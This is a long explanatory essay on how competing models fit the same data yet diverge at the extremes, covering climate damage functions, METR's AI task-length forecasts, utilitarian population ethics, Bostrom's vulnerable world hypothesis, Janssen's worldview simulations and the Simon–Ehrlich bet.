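At 1.5°C the two functions differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Economists cannot measure the effect of warming on the world economy nearly that precisely, because they cannot observe the same economy without warming. As with the logistic's ceiling, the term that determines the outcome has almost no effect in the observed range.

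There is little evidence for either function at high temperatures. Nordhaus calibrated his for warming of a few degrees and did not project beyond 6°C. Weitzman picked losses of 50 per cent at 6°C and 99 per cent at 12°C, then solved for the parameters that produce those losses. He acknowledged that "all damage functions are made up", especially for extreme situations. A defender of the quadratic could fairly say that Weitzman replaced an unsupported extrapolation with a guess.

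At the top of the range, though, evidence from physiology counts against the quadratic function. Weitzman cites work by Sherwood and Huber on the limit at which the human body can no longer shed heat. With 11 to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours of exposure would be fatal. The quadratic's estimate of a 26 per cent loss is hard to reconcile with that. Like the biologist's measurement of sugar in the flask, this evidence comes from a tested mechanism. But it is much weaker evidence about damage at 6°C, where the functions already differ by a factor of six.

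The choice of damage function has a large effect on policy advice. Some economic analyses recommended a gradual approach that would let greenhouse gases reach the equivalent of about 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Weitzman calculated that this would carry roughly a 19 per cent chance of at least 6°C of warming eventually. Under his damage function, that means the same chance of losing at least half of consumption, compared with about 0.1 per cent under the quadratic function.

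He also worked out what people should be willing to pay today in a simplified economy where all the damage arrives after 150 years and the interest rate is 6 per cent. If there is a 1 per cent chance of 12°C of warming and otherwise no warming, then by his formula, removing that risk is worth about 10 per cent of all consumption from now on with his damage function, and about 0.001 per cent with the quadratic. The figures depend heavily on how much people are assumed to dislike risk, but the two functions lead to opposite policies under the same assumptions about risk and interest.

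Weitzman tried three probability distributions for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. All three give a 50 per cent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 per cent chance of at least 4.5°C, but one puts the chance of 10°C or more at 1.4 per cent and another at less than one in a million.

Later research has not settled the matter. *Few and not so far between*, a meta-analysis of published damage estimates, found that correcting for duplicated estimates and omitted variables makes damage rise more steeply with temperature. How much more steeply depends greatly on how speculative estimates for warming above 4°C are treated. Replacing the damage function in the 2013 version of DICE with the paper's preferred one raises the social cost of carbon (the present value of the damage from one more unit of emissions) three- to fourfold.

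*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reviews other changes to the standard model. In one study, Cai and two colleagues added five interacting tipping points, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and the initial social cost of carbon rose nearly eightfold. So even advice for this decade depends on model choices that present data cannot settle.

### AI task length

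METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which the system should succeed half the time, where length is how long human experts take. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates it by running systems on 228 tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve to how their success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

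METR's first paper, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But even with an exponential, the doubling time depends on the period fitted. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, released by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. Five more doublings would bring the horizon to a working month of 167 hours in early 2027 at the fastest of these rates, autumn 2027 at the middle one and summer 2028 at the slowest.

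A Bayesian reanalysis in February 2026 also varied the form of the trend. It estimated the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI system together, and tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. One was a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. Two grew faster than that, and one levelled off. In a form of cross-validation, their predictive scores differed by at most about 6 points. All four had a Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, of 0.067. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

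The forecasts differed much more. One milestone was 80 per cent success on tasks that would take a person 125 years, a threshold taken from another group's forecast of when AI will fully automate programming. Weighting the two accelerating shapes equally gives an average date for it of about April 2031. The shape that levels off almost never reaches even one-month tasks.

A METR researcher replied that the alternatives would probably fit badly if the older data, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019, were included. He guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating curve would fit the whole period best. The statistician then refitted all four shapes to the full data. Their scores came out closer together, within about 3 points, so the older data did not help to choose a shape. The early systems also added a bend that none of the smooth curves captured well. Whether the older data should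 count at all is debatable, since the trend seems to have changed around 2024.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that the data support a plateau about equally well. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The logistic curve typically differed from the measured horizons by about 5 minutes, and METR's exponential by about 18 minutes.

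Ge and his colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the logistic. The logistic has an extra parameter, and they fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A 20-minute error on a two-hour horizon is large in minutes but small in logarithms. They also tested the curves only on the data used to fit them. They say they aim to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they accept that continued exponential growth is plausible.

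Their second model gives a reason growth might slow. It treats a system's capability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step. Each follows its own logistic curve, and rapid progress in one can keep total growth roughly exponential while the other levels off. In their fit, the basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Progress would then level off without another breakthrough of similar size.

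Newer measurements allow a rough test of the simple logistic. On METR's older set of tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August. The curve has to pass roughly between those values at its inflection in June. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection, so the ceiling is between about three and four and a half hours. METR reported a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and one of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May.

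The Opus 4.6 estimate is uncertain, but the true figure probably still exceeds that ceiling. Alexander Barry, who examined the estimate for METR, got 7 hours 11 minutes when he left out the publicly available tasks. Other reasonable curves for the success rate lowered the estimate by up to 35 per cent. Correcting for possible errors in the assumed task lengths could lower it by between 0 and 60 per cent, though these bounds are loose. The largest of these corrections, applied alone, would still leave nearly five hours.

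So the plateau predicted by the simple logistic is very likely wrong. A plateau at a hundred hours remains possible, because a logistic refitted to the new data would have a higher ceiling. METR gives this unstable ceiling as a reason for not fitting logistic curves.

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead estimate this relationship from the results of 26 AI systems. Their estimate is close to METR's assumption over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both appear as tenfold improvements on the chart.

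They do not dispute the exponential trend in the horizons measured so far. When they estimated ability directly and rescaled it, their results nearly matched METR's. They are concerned about longer tasks, because nobody knows how the length of those tasks relates to their difficulty for AI. If tasks of 50 and 500 hours turn out to be about equally hard for AI, steady progress in ability will make the horizon jump. If difficulty rises very steeply beyond 50 hours, the same progress will barely raise the horizon. The forecasts for month-long and century-long tasks depend on this relationship as well as on the shape of the trend.

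### Does new evidence arrive in time?

In principle, later data can separate all of these curves. For a decision-maker, the question is how much will already have happened by then.

Economic growth could speed up so fast that there is very little time to decide what to do. In Hanson's scenario, a new growth mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate 6 per cent above its previous value, perhaps from 3.5 per cent to 3.7. That might look like an ordinary good year, but by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. If Jones is right, there is no such hurry, but it takes many decades of slowing growth to distinguish the slowdown his model predicts from a temporary slump.

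The two climate damage functions differ by less than one percentage point at 3°C and by about five points at 4°C, so clear evidence for one over the other might come only after the world had warmed beyond 3°C. By then, the cause of the damage would be hard to reverse. Weitzman cites calculations that, if all emissions then stopped, about 70 per cent of the peak rise in carbon dioxide above its pre-industrial level would remain after a century, and about 40 per cent after a thousand years.

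AI progress is fast enough for useful evidence to arrive within a year or two. Suppose the horizon doubles every 130 days. If it stopped growing today, after a year it would be a seventh of the exponential forecast, a gap larger than even METR's wide error margins. An acceleration is harder to detect. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite in about three and a half years, but after one year it would be only about 25 per cent above the exponential forecast. The gap would reach a factor of two, METR's usual margin of error for a single system, after about eighteen months.

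METR doesn't have tasks long enough to tell the two forecasts apart. If the starting point is 16 hours, telling them apart after eighteen months would require tasks of roughly 300 to 600 hours, and METR's current set has none longer than 30 hours. Only 31 of its tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the public chart ends with that system. The two-technology model of Ge and his colleagues stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it, so the published measurements stop shortly before they could have tested the model.

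Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to build and it is not obvious what they should contain. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, points out in a piece for METR that most months-long human work involves collaboration, whereas every task in the set is self-contained, with no repeated exchanges with a person. The data therefore cannot show whether a three-year horizon means that an AI system can do a three-year project entirely alone or only with regular feedback from a manager. Kwa also notes that much depends on the missing evidence. In one prominent forecasting model, changing a single parameter, which controls how quickly successive doublings get easier, moves the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

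## Why does the choice of theory matter more as capabilities expand?

Moral theories, like growth models, can fit the same evidence and diverge outside it. For moral theories, the evidence is people's judgements about familiar situations, such as that robbing the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good. Almost every theory with a following accounts for these judgements, because few people would take it seriously if it didn't. But these theories can conflict over situations nobody has faced, and a new capability can turn one of those situations into a real decision.

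### Agreement on ordinary cases

Scott Alexander (2018) points out in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* that people with strong arms usually have strong grips, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Similarly, Scandinavians come out happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin Americans when they ask about positive emotions, and Africans when they ask how meaningful life is.

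By all these measures, a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. A child who learns the word "happy" from such cases might take it to mean "satisfied with life" or "full of positive emotion", because the cases fit both meanings. Two adults who learned different meanings will both say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. They will disagree about Costa Rica and Finland, but such questions may come up so rarely that neither notices that they mean different things by the word.

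Alexander thinks that morality has the same structure. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn what is right and wrong from ordinary cases, and they find a moral theory plausible largely because it matches their judgements about those cases.
2. The theories that people find plausible therefore agree about ordinary cases.
3. They agree for different reasons. A utilitarian gives to charity because it increases welfare, a religious believer because God commands it, and someone who believes in moral rules because a rule requires it.
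4. People with much greater powers could pursue any one of these reasons to an extreme, at the expense of the others.
5. At that point the theories recommend very different things, and the ordinary cases give no help in choosing between them.

Alexander's extreme utilitarian fills the universe with rats on heroin, and his extreme believer spends all of time singing praises inside giant jewelled cubes. He then decides the comparison with grip strength is too mild. The person with the strongest arm still has a good grip, but the believer would see a universe of drugged rats as an abomination, not a close second-best. He prefers a comparison with the San Francisco area's trains. Several lines share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so passengers on that stretch can take any of them. After West Oakland, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

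The conflict can also arise within one person. Someone who takes morality to be "whatever all the good theories recommend" has a usable rule as long as those theories agree. Once the theories diverge, every option violates part of what that person meant by morality, and the options may all seem awful.

### When population becomes a choice

Alexander says that utilitarianism works fine as long as creating and destroying people is hard. Two versions of it show why. The *total* view ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare, and the *average* view ranks them by welfare per person. If the number of people is fixed at N, the total is always N times the average, so the two views rank every possible outcome identically, and no one could tell from a person's choices which view they hold.

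Now suppose people can choose between two worlds:

| | People | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller world | 10 billion | 80 | 800 billion | 80 |
| Larger world | 10 trillion | 1 | 10 trillion | 1 |

The larger world is 12.5 times as good as the smaller one on the total view, but the smaller one is 80 times as good on the average view. The total view can rank a huge population with lives barely worth living above a smaller, better-off one, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

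The disagreement develops gradually rather than starting suddenly at ten trillion people. The two views disagree about a policy if it moves population and average welfare in opposite directions and the proportional change in population is larger. Suppose that, across policies, the two changes (measured as logarithms) follow independent bell curves centred on no change. If the typical change in population is s times the typical change in welfare, the two views disagree about a policy with probability arctan(s)/π.

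| Typical population change, relative to welfare change | Policies on which the two views disagree |
|---|---|
| One hundredth | 0.3% |
| One tenth | 3% |
| Equal | 25% |
| Ten times | 47% |

As power over population grows in the calculation, the difference between the theories goes from being nearly irrelevant to mattering for almost half of all choices, though real policies are not drawn at random.

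New capabilities can also make previously irrelevant numbers matter. *Critical-level* utilitarians subtract a fixed amount c from each person's welfare before adding up, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above c. When the population is fixed, this lowers every total by the same amount, so the rankings don't change. In the choice between the two worlds, any c above about 0.92 makes the smaller one better. Like the extra term in the earlier growth curve, c affects the result only outside the familiar cases.

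Even people who accept the average view can disagree about the ageing drug, depending on whether they average welfare over lives or over years. Suppose that births hold steady, life expectancy rises from 80 to 120, and crowding makes each year of life a fifth worse. Each person then gets 120 × 0.8 = 96 units of lifetime welfare instead of 80, so average welfare rises by 20 per cent per life but falls by 20 per cent per year lived. A regulator who uses the average view to judge the drug has to choose between the two averages, a choice that can be left open as long as everyone lives about 80 years.

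### Moral theory as curve fitting

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, treats moral philosophy as literally a case of curve fitting, an idea he credits to the economist Robin Hanson. Our intuitions about cases are the data points, and moral theories are the curves we fit to them. Intuitions contain errors, as measurements do, so the best theory will probably contradict some of them.

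A philosopher who adds an exception to a theory for every awkward case is *overfitting*, or fitting the noise, and the resulting theory is a poor guide to new cases. Beckstead instead proposes a Bayesian approach, in which a theory's credibility after we consult our intuitions depends on how credible it was beforehand and how probable it makes those intuitions. The more error we expect in our intuitions, the more we rely on our prior judgement, which for many people includes a preference for simple theories.

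Beckstead argues that we should expect a lot of error in our moral intuitions. Whole societies have confidently accepted slavery, and Aristotle defended it. Psychologists have also found that people are insensitive to quantities. In one study, people would pay only 20 per cent more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the first reduction is three times as large. This gives us reason to worry about intuitions involving ten trillion people.

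Such errors are also likely to be correlated. Beckstead imagines an unreliable compass that someone has set to favour the direction it once happened to point. Taking a hundred more readings will not reveal where north is. Likewise, if one bias distorts our judgement of a case, fifty variations on the case give us almost no further evidence. He therefore thinks philosophers are too quick to reject otherwise good theories because of a few striking counterexamples.

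He makes an exception for some counterexamples, including one from Parfit against the average view. In Hell One, a number of people suffer terribly. Hell Two contains the same people and many more who suffer slightly less. Average welfare is higher in Hell Two, so the average view implies, absurdly, that it is the better world. People who liked the average view had mostly been thinking about trade-offs between the number of people and their quality of life when everyone is well off. They had extended it without checking to miserable populations, about which almost everyone has firm opinions.

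The case for error is convincing, but relying on simplicity is as risky here as it was with growth curves, where it favoured the exponential. The total view may likewise be simple but wrong. Beckstead notes that the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin doubt that simplicity has much value as a standard in ethics.

Ethicists also can't test their theories as growth forecasters can, by waiting for the tenth doubling and measuring again. If people built the world of ten trillion, they would learn what it was like to live there, but they could still disagree about whether creating it had been an improvement.

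### Agreement about means and agreement about ends

People with very different moral outlooks agree on a great deal. Nearly everyone wants people to be healthy, prosperous and free to run their own lives. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that this agreement is weak evidence of shared ultimate values, because health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose.

Hedonists think a life goes well when it has pleasure in it, and preference theorists think it goes well when people get what they want. Neither regards physical health as good in itself, but both favour it because sick people tend to have less pleasure and fewer satisfied preferences. If medicine made everyone healthy and technology could then shape experience directly, hedonists and preference theorists would favour different things. A life designed for maximum pleasure might become uniform bliss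 with hardly any preferences left, which a preference theorist would see as a loss.

Forethought compares two theories to two lists of improvements, each in order of priority. Both lists might begin with curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty, and agree for a long way down. Eventually the shared items run out, and the next item on one list may rule out the next on the other. A companion essay, *No Easy Eutopia*, sets out the view that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of what the best ones would. If that is right, even a small remaining disagreement could leave one side without most of what it values.

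Some present agreement may also be the result of pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, when its president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Most people have also done little moral reflection, and views that are close now may diverge as people reflect more. Similarly, two walkers who set off from the same spot in directions 5 degrees apart are less than a metre apart after 10 metres, but almost nine miles apart after 100 miles.

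These arguments show that agreement could break down, but not how soon, and Forethought accepts that the lists might overlap until the very distant future. Some disputes should also shrink as people learn more, because they are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Groups with different ideals can also sometimes share a project. Those who want bliss and those who want wisdom might settle on a society whose members have both.

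### How dangerous are undiscovered technologies?

Expanded capabilities also raise the stakes of disagreements about facts. The Astera Institute, a research organisation, has the motto "The future, faster." In *Which Future?* (2026), a talk given there, the physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether faster is better. The answer depends on how dangerous undiscovered technologies are, and nobody can examine them in advance.

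In 1954, the designers of Castle Bravo, an American test of a thermonuclear bomb, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. The bomb contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had wrongly assumed that one of them, lithium-7, would stay inert. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), they had given a range of 4 to 8 megatons. But that range allowed only for wrong numbers in a model that left out the lithium-7 reaction.

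Physicists had earlier considered a far worse possibility, that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They correctly calculated that it would not. Both Nielsen and Bostrom say it was lucky that the mistake was in the other calculation.

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines physicists discovering how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of fissile material that is very hard to produce, but nobody knew this before doing the physics.

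His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition:

- states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from carrying out a crime;
- no dependable mechanism exists for solving global problems of cooperation;
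- people have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years.

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Because it sets no date, no run of safe inventions could refute it. A safe run does count against high levels of danger, but how much it shows about the future is another matter. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been 1,000 major inventions, that none was a black ball, and that each had the same independent chance of being one:

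| Chance that an invention is a black ball | Chance of 1,000 safe inventions | Chance that the next 10,000 are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | under 0.01% |

The past record hardly distinguishes the first row from the second, and is only mild evidence against the third. Yet across the rows, the chance of disaster over the next 10,000 inventions ranges from fairly low to near certainty. The table also assumes that future inventions will be no more dangerous than past ones, which is an extrapolation.

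Nielsen thinks it more useful to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, at vast expense. He believes bioengineering is now making world-changing destruction possible for much smaller groups. He thinks artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would very likely discover cheap and simple ways to cause catastrophe. He acknowledges that other people have very different intuitions.

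In an earlier essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he traces that difference to training. Physicists and chemists know that two inert lumps of metal, brought together in the right way, can destroy a city, so they expect nature to hold more surprises. He suspects that economists have less feeling for what might be hidden in the physical world, while physicists and chemists often have poor intuitions about scarcity. This guess doesn't show which group is right, but it would explain why well-informed people still disagree.

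The empirical and moral disagreements interact. Suppose speeding up research would improve the lives of the 10 billion people now alive by a tenth, a gain equivalent to 1 billion full lives. Later generations would have got the technology anyway, so they gain nothing. But the speed-up also adds a small risk of extinction, which would kill everyone alive and prevent 10 trillion equally good future lives.

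On the total view, an added risk of 1 in 10,000 means an expected loss of about 1 billion lives, so any greater risk makes the speed-up a mistake. On standard *person-affecting* views, as Beckstead describes them, nothing is lost when a possible person never comes into existence, so only the interests of people alive today count. The speed-up is then a mistake only if the risk exceeds 1 in 10. People who hold either view can support the speed-up if they agree that the risk is 1 in a million, and oppose it if they agree that the risk is 1 in 5. If the risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, whether they should support the speed-up depends on which view they hold.

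Bostrom's suggested responses raise further conflicts. The most general protection against individuals with black-ball technologies would be surveillance thorough enough to catch anyone preparing an attack. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, and calculates that at $140 per person a year the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Someone who thinks black balls likely may consider that a good price for the protection, while someone who thinks them very unlikely will see a ready-made instrument of tyranny. Bostrom mentions serious downsides but says little about them.

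A milder policy is *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The order of discovery can matter a great deal. For instance, a reliable missile shield would have a different effect if it arrived before long-range missiles than after them. But the policy requires some ability to predict whether a technology will be dangerous before anyone discovers it. Nielsen doubts that good and bad uses can be separated at the deepest level. Researchers who want to deliver gene therapy with viruses need to understand how viruses evade the immune system, which could also help someone design a pandemic.

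### Can people avoid the conflict?

A commenter on Alexander's essay objects that no one has to leap from ordinary cases to extreme ones, because people have always extended their moral code gradually, adding rules for new situations and revising old ones to fit. On this view, it is a mistake to ask for a theory that covers every imaginable world, because no morality works independently of the world it is for.

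This is how people have coped with most new powers, and it works well when each step is small and people can see the results before taking the next. It works less well for the ageing drug. The regulator could license it to a few thousand volunteers first, but the trial wouldn't show the effects of crowding, which appear only when billions take it. Two societies could also extend their norms gradually and carefully and still end up far apart, like the walkers, and a society that starts with a serious moral error may extend that too. The reply is most persuasive if people can also put off irreversible choices while their norms catch up.

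Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, have another answer. If one theory is correct, then the theories that conflict with it are wrong. Alexander concedes that his problem arises only for people who, like him, think that morality depends on our conception of it. He tells realists to do what is actually ethical.

He seems to concede too much. The growth curve example also had a true answer, but that didn't help an observer with only five doublings of data. A realist regulator still has to find out whether the total view is correct, and the ordinary cases don't settle that. Realism arguably makes the choice of theory more important, since a wrong choice is then a mistake and not just a departure from someone's preferences.

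Forethought considers eventual agreement among careful thinkers more likely if realism is true, but warns that the correct view might seem strange or even alien to most people. They could then accept it without acting on it, or avoid learning about it. If realism is false, Forethought sees little reason to expect agreement. Even two classical utilitarians would need to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently, and nothing outside their own preferences would determine the answers.

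A third group of critics doubts that the extreme cases deserve so much attention. *The train to crazy town* sets out the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that any theory that can rank all possible options and gives some weight to welfare leads to one of two results, both hard to accept. Suppose option A is better than option B in every respect except welfare, that this advantage is worth some large amount K, and that we keep adding welfare to B. If the value of extra welfare can grow without limit, it eventually exceeds K, and welfare overrides everything else. If its value has a limit, extra welfare must eventually count for almost nothing, however many people are involved.

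Cowen suggests that utilitarianism is a "mid-scale theory", suited to questions such as whether rent control works but not to infinite populations or the whole of nature. We similarly use Newton's physics for ordinary speeds but not for speeds near that of light. Physicists have relativity for those speeds, but someone who restricts utilitarianism to the middle scale has to rely on case-by-case judgement elsewhere. Beckstead gives good reasons to distrust such judgement about very large numbers.

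New capabilities may also remove some moral conflicts. Another comment on Alexander's essay suggests that if doctors could correct genetic defects, fewer people would want abortions, and a bitter controversy would matter less. Nobody knows whether such cases will outnumber the new conflicts.

The total and average views can disagree about choices as ordinary as how many children people should have, not just about unlikely ones such as whether to fill the universe with drugged rats. Forethought estimates that if American women had gone on having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people. On the total view, the smaller families of the past two centuries have arguably caused an enormous loss of welfare, but on a person-affecting view, the children who were never born lost nothing.

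## Where do worldviews come from, and does evidence change them?

People who think nature is fragile tend to have different opinions about markets and government from people who think it is robust, although these subjects have no obvious logical connection. *Cultural Theory*, a 1990 book by Michael Thompson, Richard Ellis and Aaron Wildavsky that builds on the anthropologist Mary Douglas, explains the pattern by the way people live together. According to the summary in Janssen (2002), *A Future of Surprises*, the theory asks how strongly a group directs a person's choices, and how many outside rules the person must follow. Three combinations produce people who try to shape events:

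- *Hierarchists* belong to strong groups with many rules. They think nature is stable within limits that experts can find, and they favour regulation.
- *Egalitarians* belong to strong groups with few rules. They think nature is fragile, and they favour prevention and lower consumption.
- *Individualists* have weak group ties and few rules. They think nature is robust, and they favour growth and adapting to problems as they arise.

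Fatalists, who follow many rules but belong to no strong group, see no point in trying to steer the world.

If the theory is right, people's beliefs about nature come only partly from evidence about nature. Someone who wants a community where everyone consumes less finds it useful to believe that resources are fixed, as someone who dislikes regulation finds it useful to believe that nature recovers by itself. Janssen treats the types as simplifications and says each person is a mixture of them.

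### Worldviews inside a model

In the 1990s a team at the Dutch national institute for public health and the environment built these types into TARGETS, a computer model of global population, energy, water and food. *Towards integrated assessment of global change* (Rotmans and de Vries, 1997) introduces the experiments. The team gave each type a view of nature, which set the disputed quantities in the model, and a style of policy. They called a run a *utopia* if the policy suited the way the simulated world worked, and a *dystopia* if it did not. *Energy Systems in Transition* (de Vries, Beusen and Janssen, 1997) uses the same pairings for world energy. Donella Meadows, a co-author of the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, explained that the TARGETS team did not try to guess which type is right.

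The method is easiest to follow in a much smaller model of the economy and climate, which Janssen (1995), in *The Battle of Perspectives*, built at the same institute. He gave the three types these beliefs:

| | Individualist | Hierarchist | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming if carbon dioxide doubles | 0.5°C | 2.5°C | 5.5°C |
| Economic damage at 3°C of warming | none | 1.3% | 32% |
| Technological progress | fast | moderate | slow |
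| Cost of cutting emissions | high | moderate | low |

The hierarchist's 2.5°C was the central estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) at the time, and the other two figures came from the edges of the scientific literature. Janssen then let each type govern each kind of world for a century without learning anything:

| | Individualist policy | Hierarchist policy | Egalitarian policy |
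|---|---|---|---|
| Robust world | Growth above 2% a year, 0.5°C of warming | Low growth | Low growth, money wasted on leaving fossil fuels |
| World stable within limits | Consumption per person collapses, 2.5°C | Growth of 1.5%, 1.5°C | Low growth, temperature stabilises |
| Fragile world | The economy collapses, over 2.5°C | Consumption per person declines, over 2.5°C | Growth of about 1%, 1°C |

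Egalitarians who govern a robust world give up growth, but individualists who govern a fragile world do much more harm because they ruin its economy.

Some of this comes from the way Janssen set up the policies. He chose the growth targets by running the utopias and seeing what worked, so the utopias turn out well, as expected. His individualists also follow an odd rule. When growth falls below 2 per cent, they multiply the share of output invested by the ratio of 2 per cent to the actual growth rate. At 1 per cent growth the share doubles every year, and it can reach 100 per cent, which would leave nothing to consume. No real government would do this, so the collapses in consumption are weak evidence about real free-market policies. The waste in the robust world doesn't depend on this rule.

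Janssen's three types disagree only about parameters. He acknowledges that real differences in perspective would also affect the equations.

### Simulated policymakers who learn

In those runs nobody notices when a policy is failing. Janssen and de Vries (1998), in a journal article also called *The Battle of Perspectives*, let simulated policymakers change their perspective in response to what they observe. Janssen's 1995 paper sets out how the learning works. There are 50 policymakers, each with some mixture of the three perspectives, and every year the model repeats four steps:

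1. Each policymaker calculates how much warming to expect from the measured carbon dioxide.
2. The model compares this figure with the measured warming. A policymaker who is wrong by less than a tolerance, 0.5°C in the main runs, has no reason to change.
3. Perspectives that predicted well are more likely to be copied into the next year's population, with some random mixing and mutation.
4. The average of the 50 perspectives determines how much the world invests and how fast it gives up fossil fuels.

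We can calculate from the equations when each type will be surprised. The gap between expected and measured warming is the difference between the believed and true effects of a doubling of carbon dioxide, multiplied by the number of doublings so far. In a fragile world, the individualist's figure is wrong by 5°C per doubling, so the gap reaches 0.5°C after a tenth of a doubling. This takes a rise in carbon dioxide of about 7 per cent, plus a delay while the oceans warm. In a robust world, egalitarians are surprised equally soon. Hierarchists are wrong there by only 2°C per doubling, so carbon dioxide has to rise by about 19 per cent before the gap reaches 0.5°C and they notice.

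People with extreme views may therefore learn faster than moderates. Janssen found something like this in the 2002 version, which used somewhat different rules. In a world without human-induced climate change, the economy did better over the century if egalitarians were in charge at the start than if hierarchists were, because the egalitarians found out sooner that they were wrong.

Janssen (1999) ran each experiment in *An Evolutionary Integrated Modeling Approach* 100 times and reported averages. In the fragile world, emissions fell to less than half their initial level, but temperatures still rose by about 2.5°C in a century. In the world that is stable within limits, emissions settled about 50 per cent above their initial level and temperatures rose by 1.5°C. Policy responded to how each world worked, but in the fragile world it responded too late to prevent serious warming.

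The 2002 version shows how much delay matters. Individualists govern a fragile world, which warms by more than 4°C if they never learn. Warming in 2100 is 1°C lower if they give way to egalitarians in 2030, but only 0.5°C lower if they ignore some of the evidence and the change comes twenty years later.

Misleading evidence can also move people away from the truth. In another experiment, egalitarians start in charge of a fragile world, but an unrelated cooling effect hides the warming until about 2050. Support shifts to the other two perspectives, emission cuts slow, and the world ends the century about 1°C warmer than it would have been without the cooling effect.

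These simulations cannot show whether evidence changes people's worldviews, because the modellers assumed that it does. Janssen says his agents adapt because he built them to. The agents also change their values when their forecasts fail, so a simulated individualist who concludes that the climate is sensitive automatically becomes less interested in growth. A real individualist might accept the same conclusion and propose a market solution.

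Scientists eventually narrowed the disputed number. In 2021 the IPCC put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide very likely between 2 and 5°C, a range that excludes both the individualist's 0.5°C and the egalitarian's 5.5°C. This took about a quarter of a century, and people still disagree about climate policy.

### The bet on five metals

In 1980 the ecologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, expected a growing population to make resources scarcer. The economist Julian Simon expected human ingenuity to make them cheaper, and he challenged Ehrlich to bet on it. According to Voronoi, Simon let Ehrlich choose the resources, and Ehrlich chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if their inflation-adjusted prices were higher in September 1990 than in September 1980, and Ehrlich would pay it if they were lower.

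All five metals fell in price. Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* puts the average decline at 36 per cent, in a decade when the world's population grew by 850 million. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07 but did not change his mind. Meadows reports that he called the bet meaningless and compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that all is well so far.

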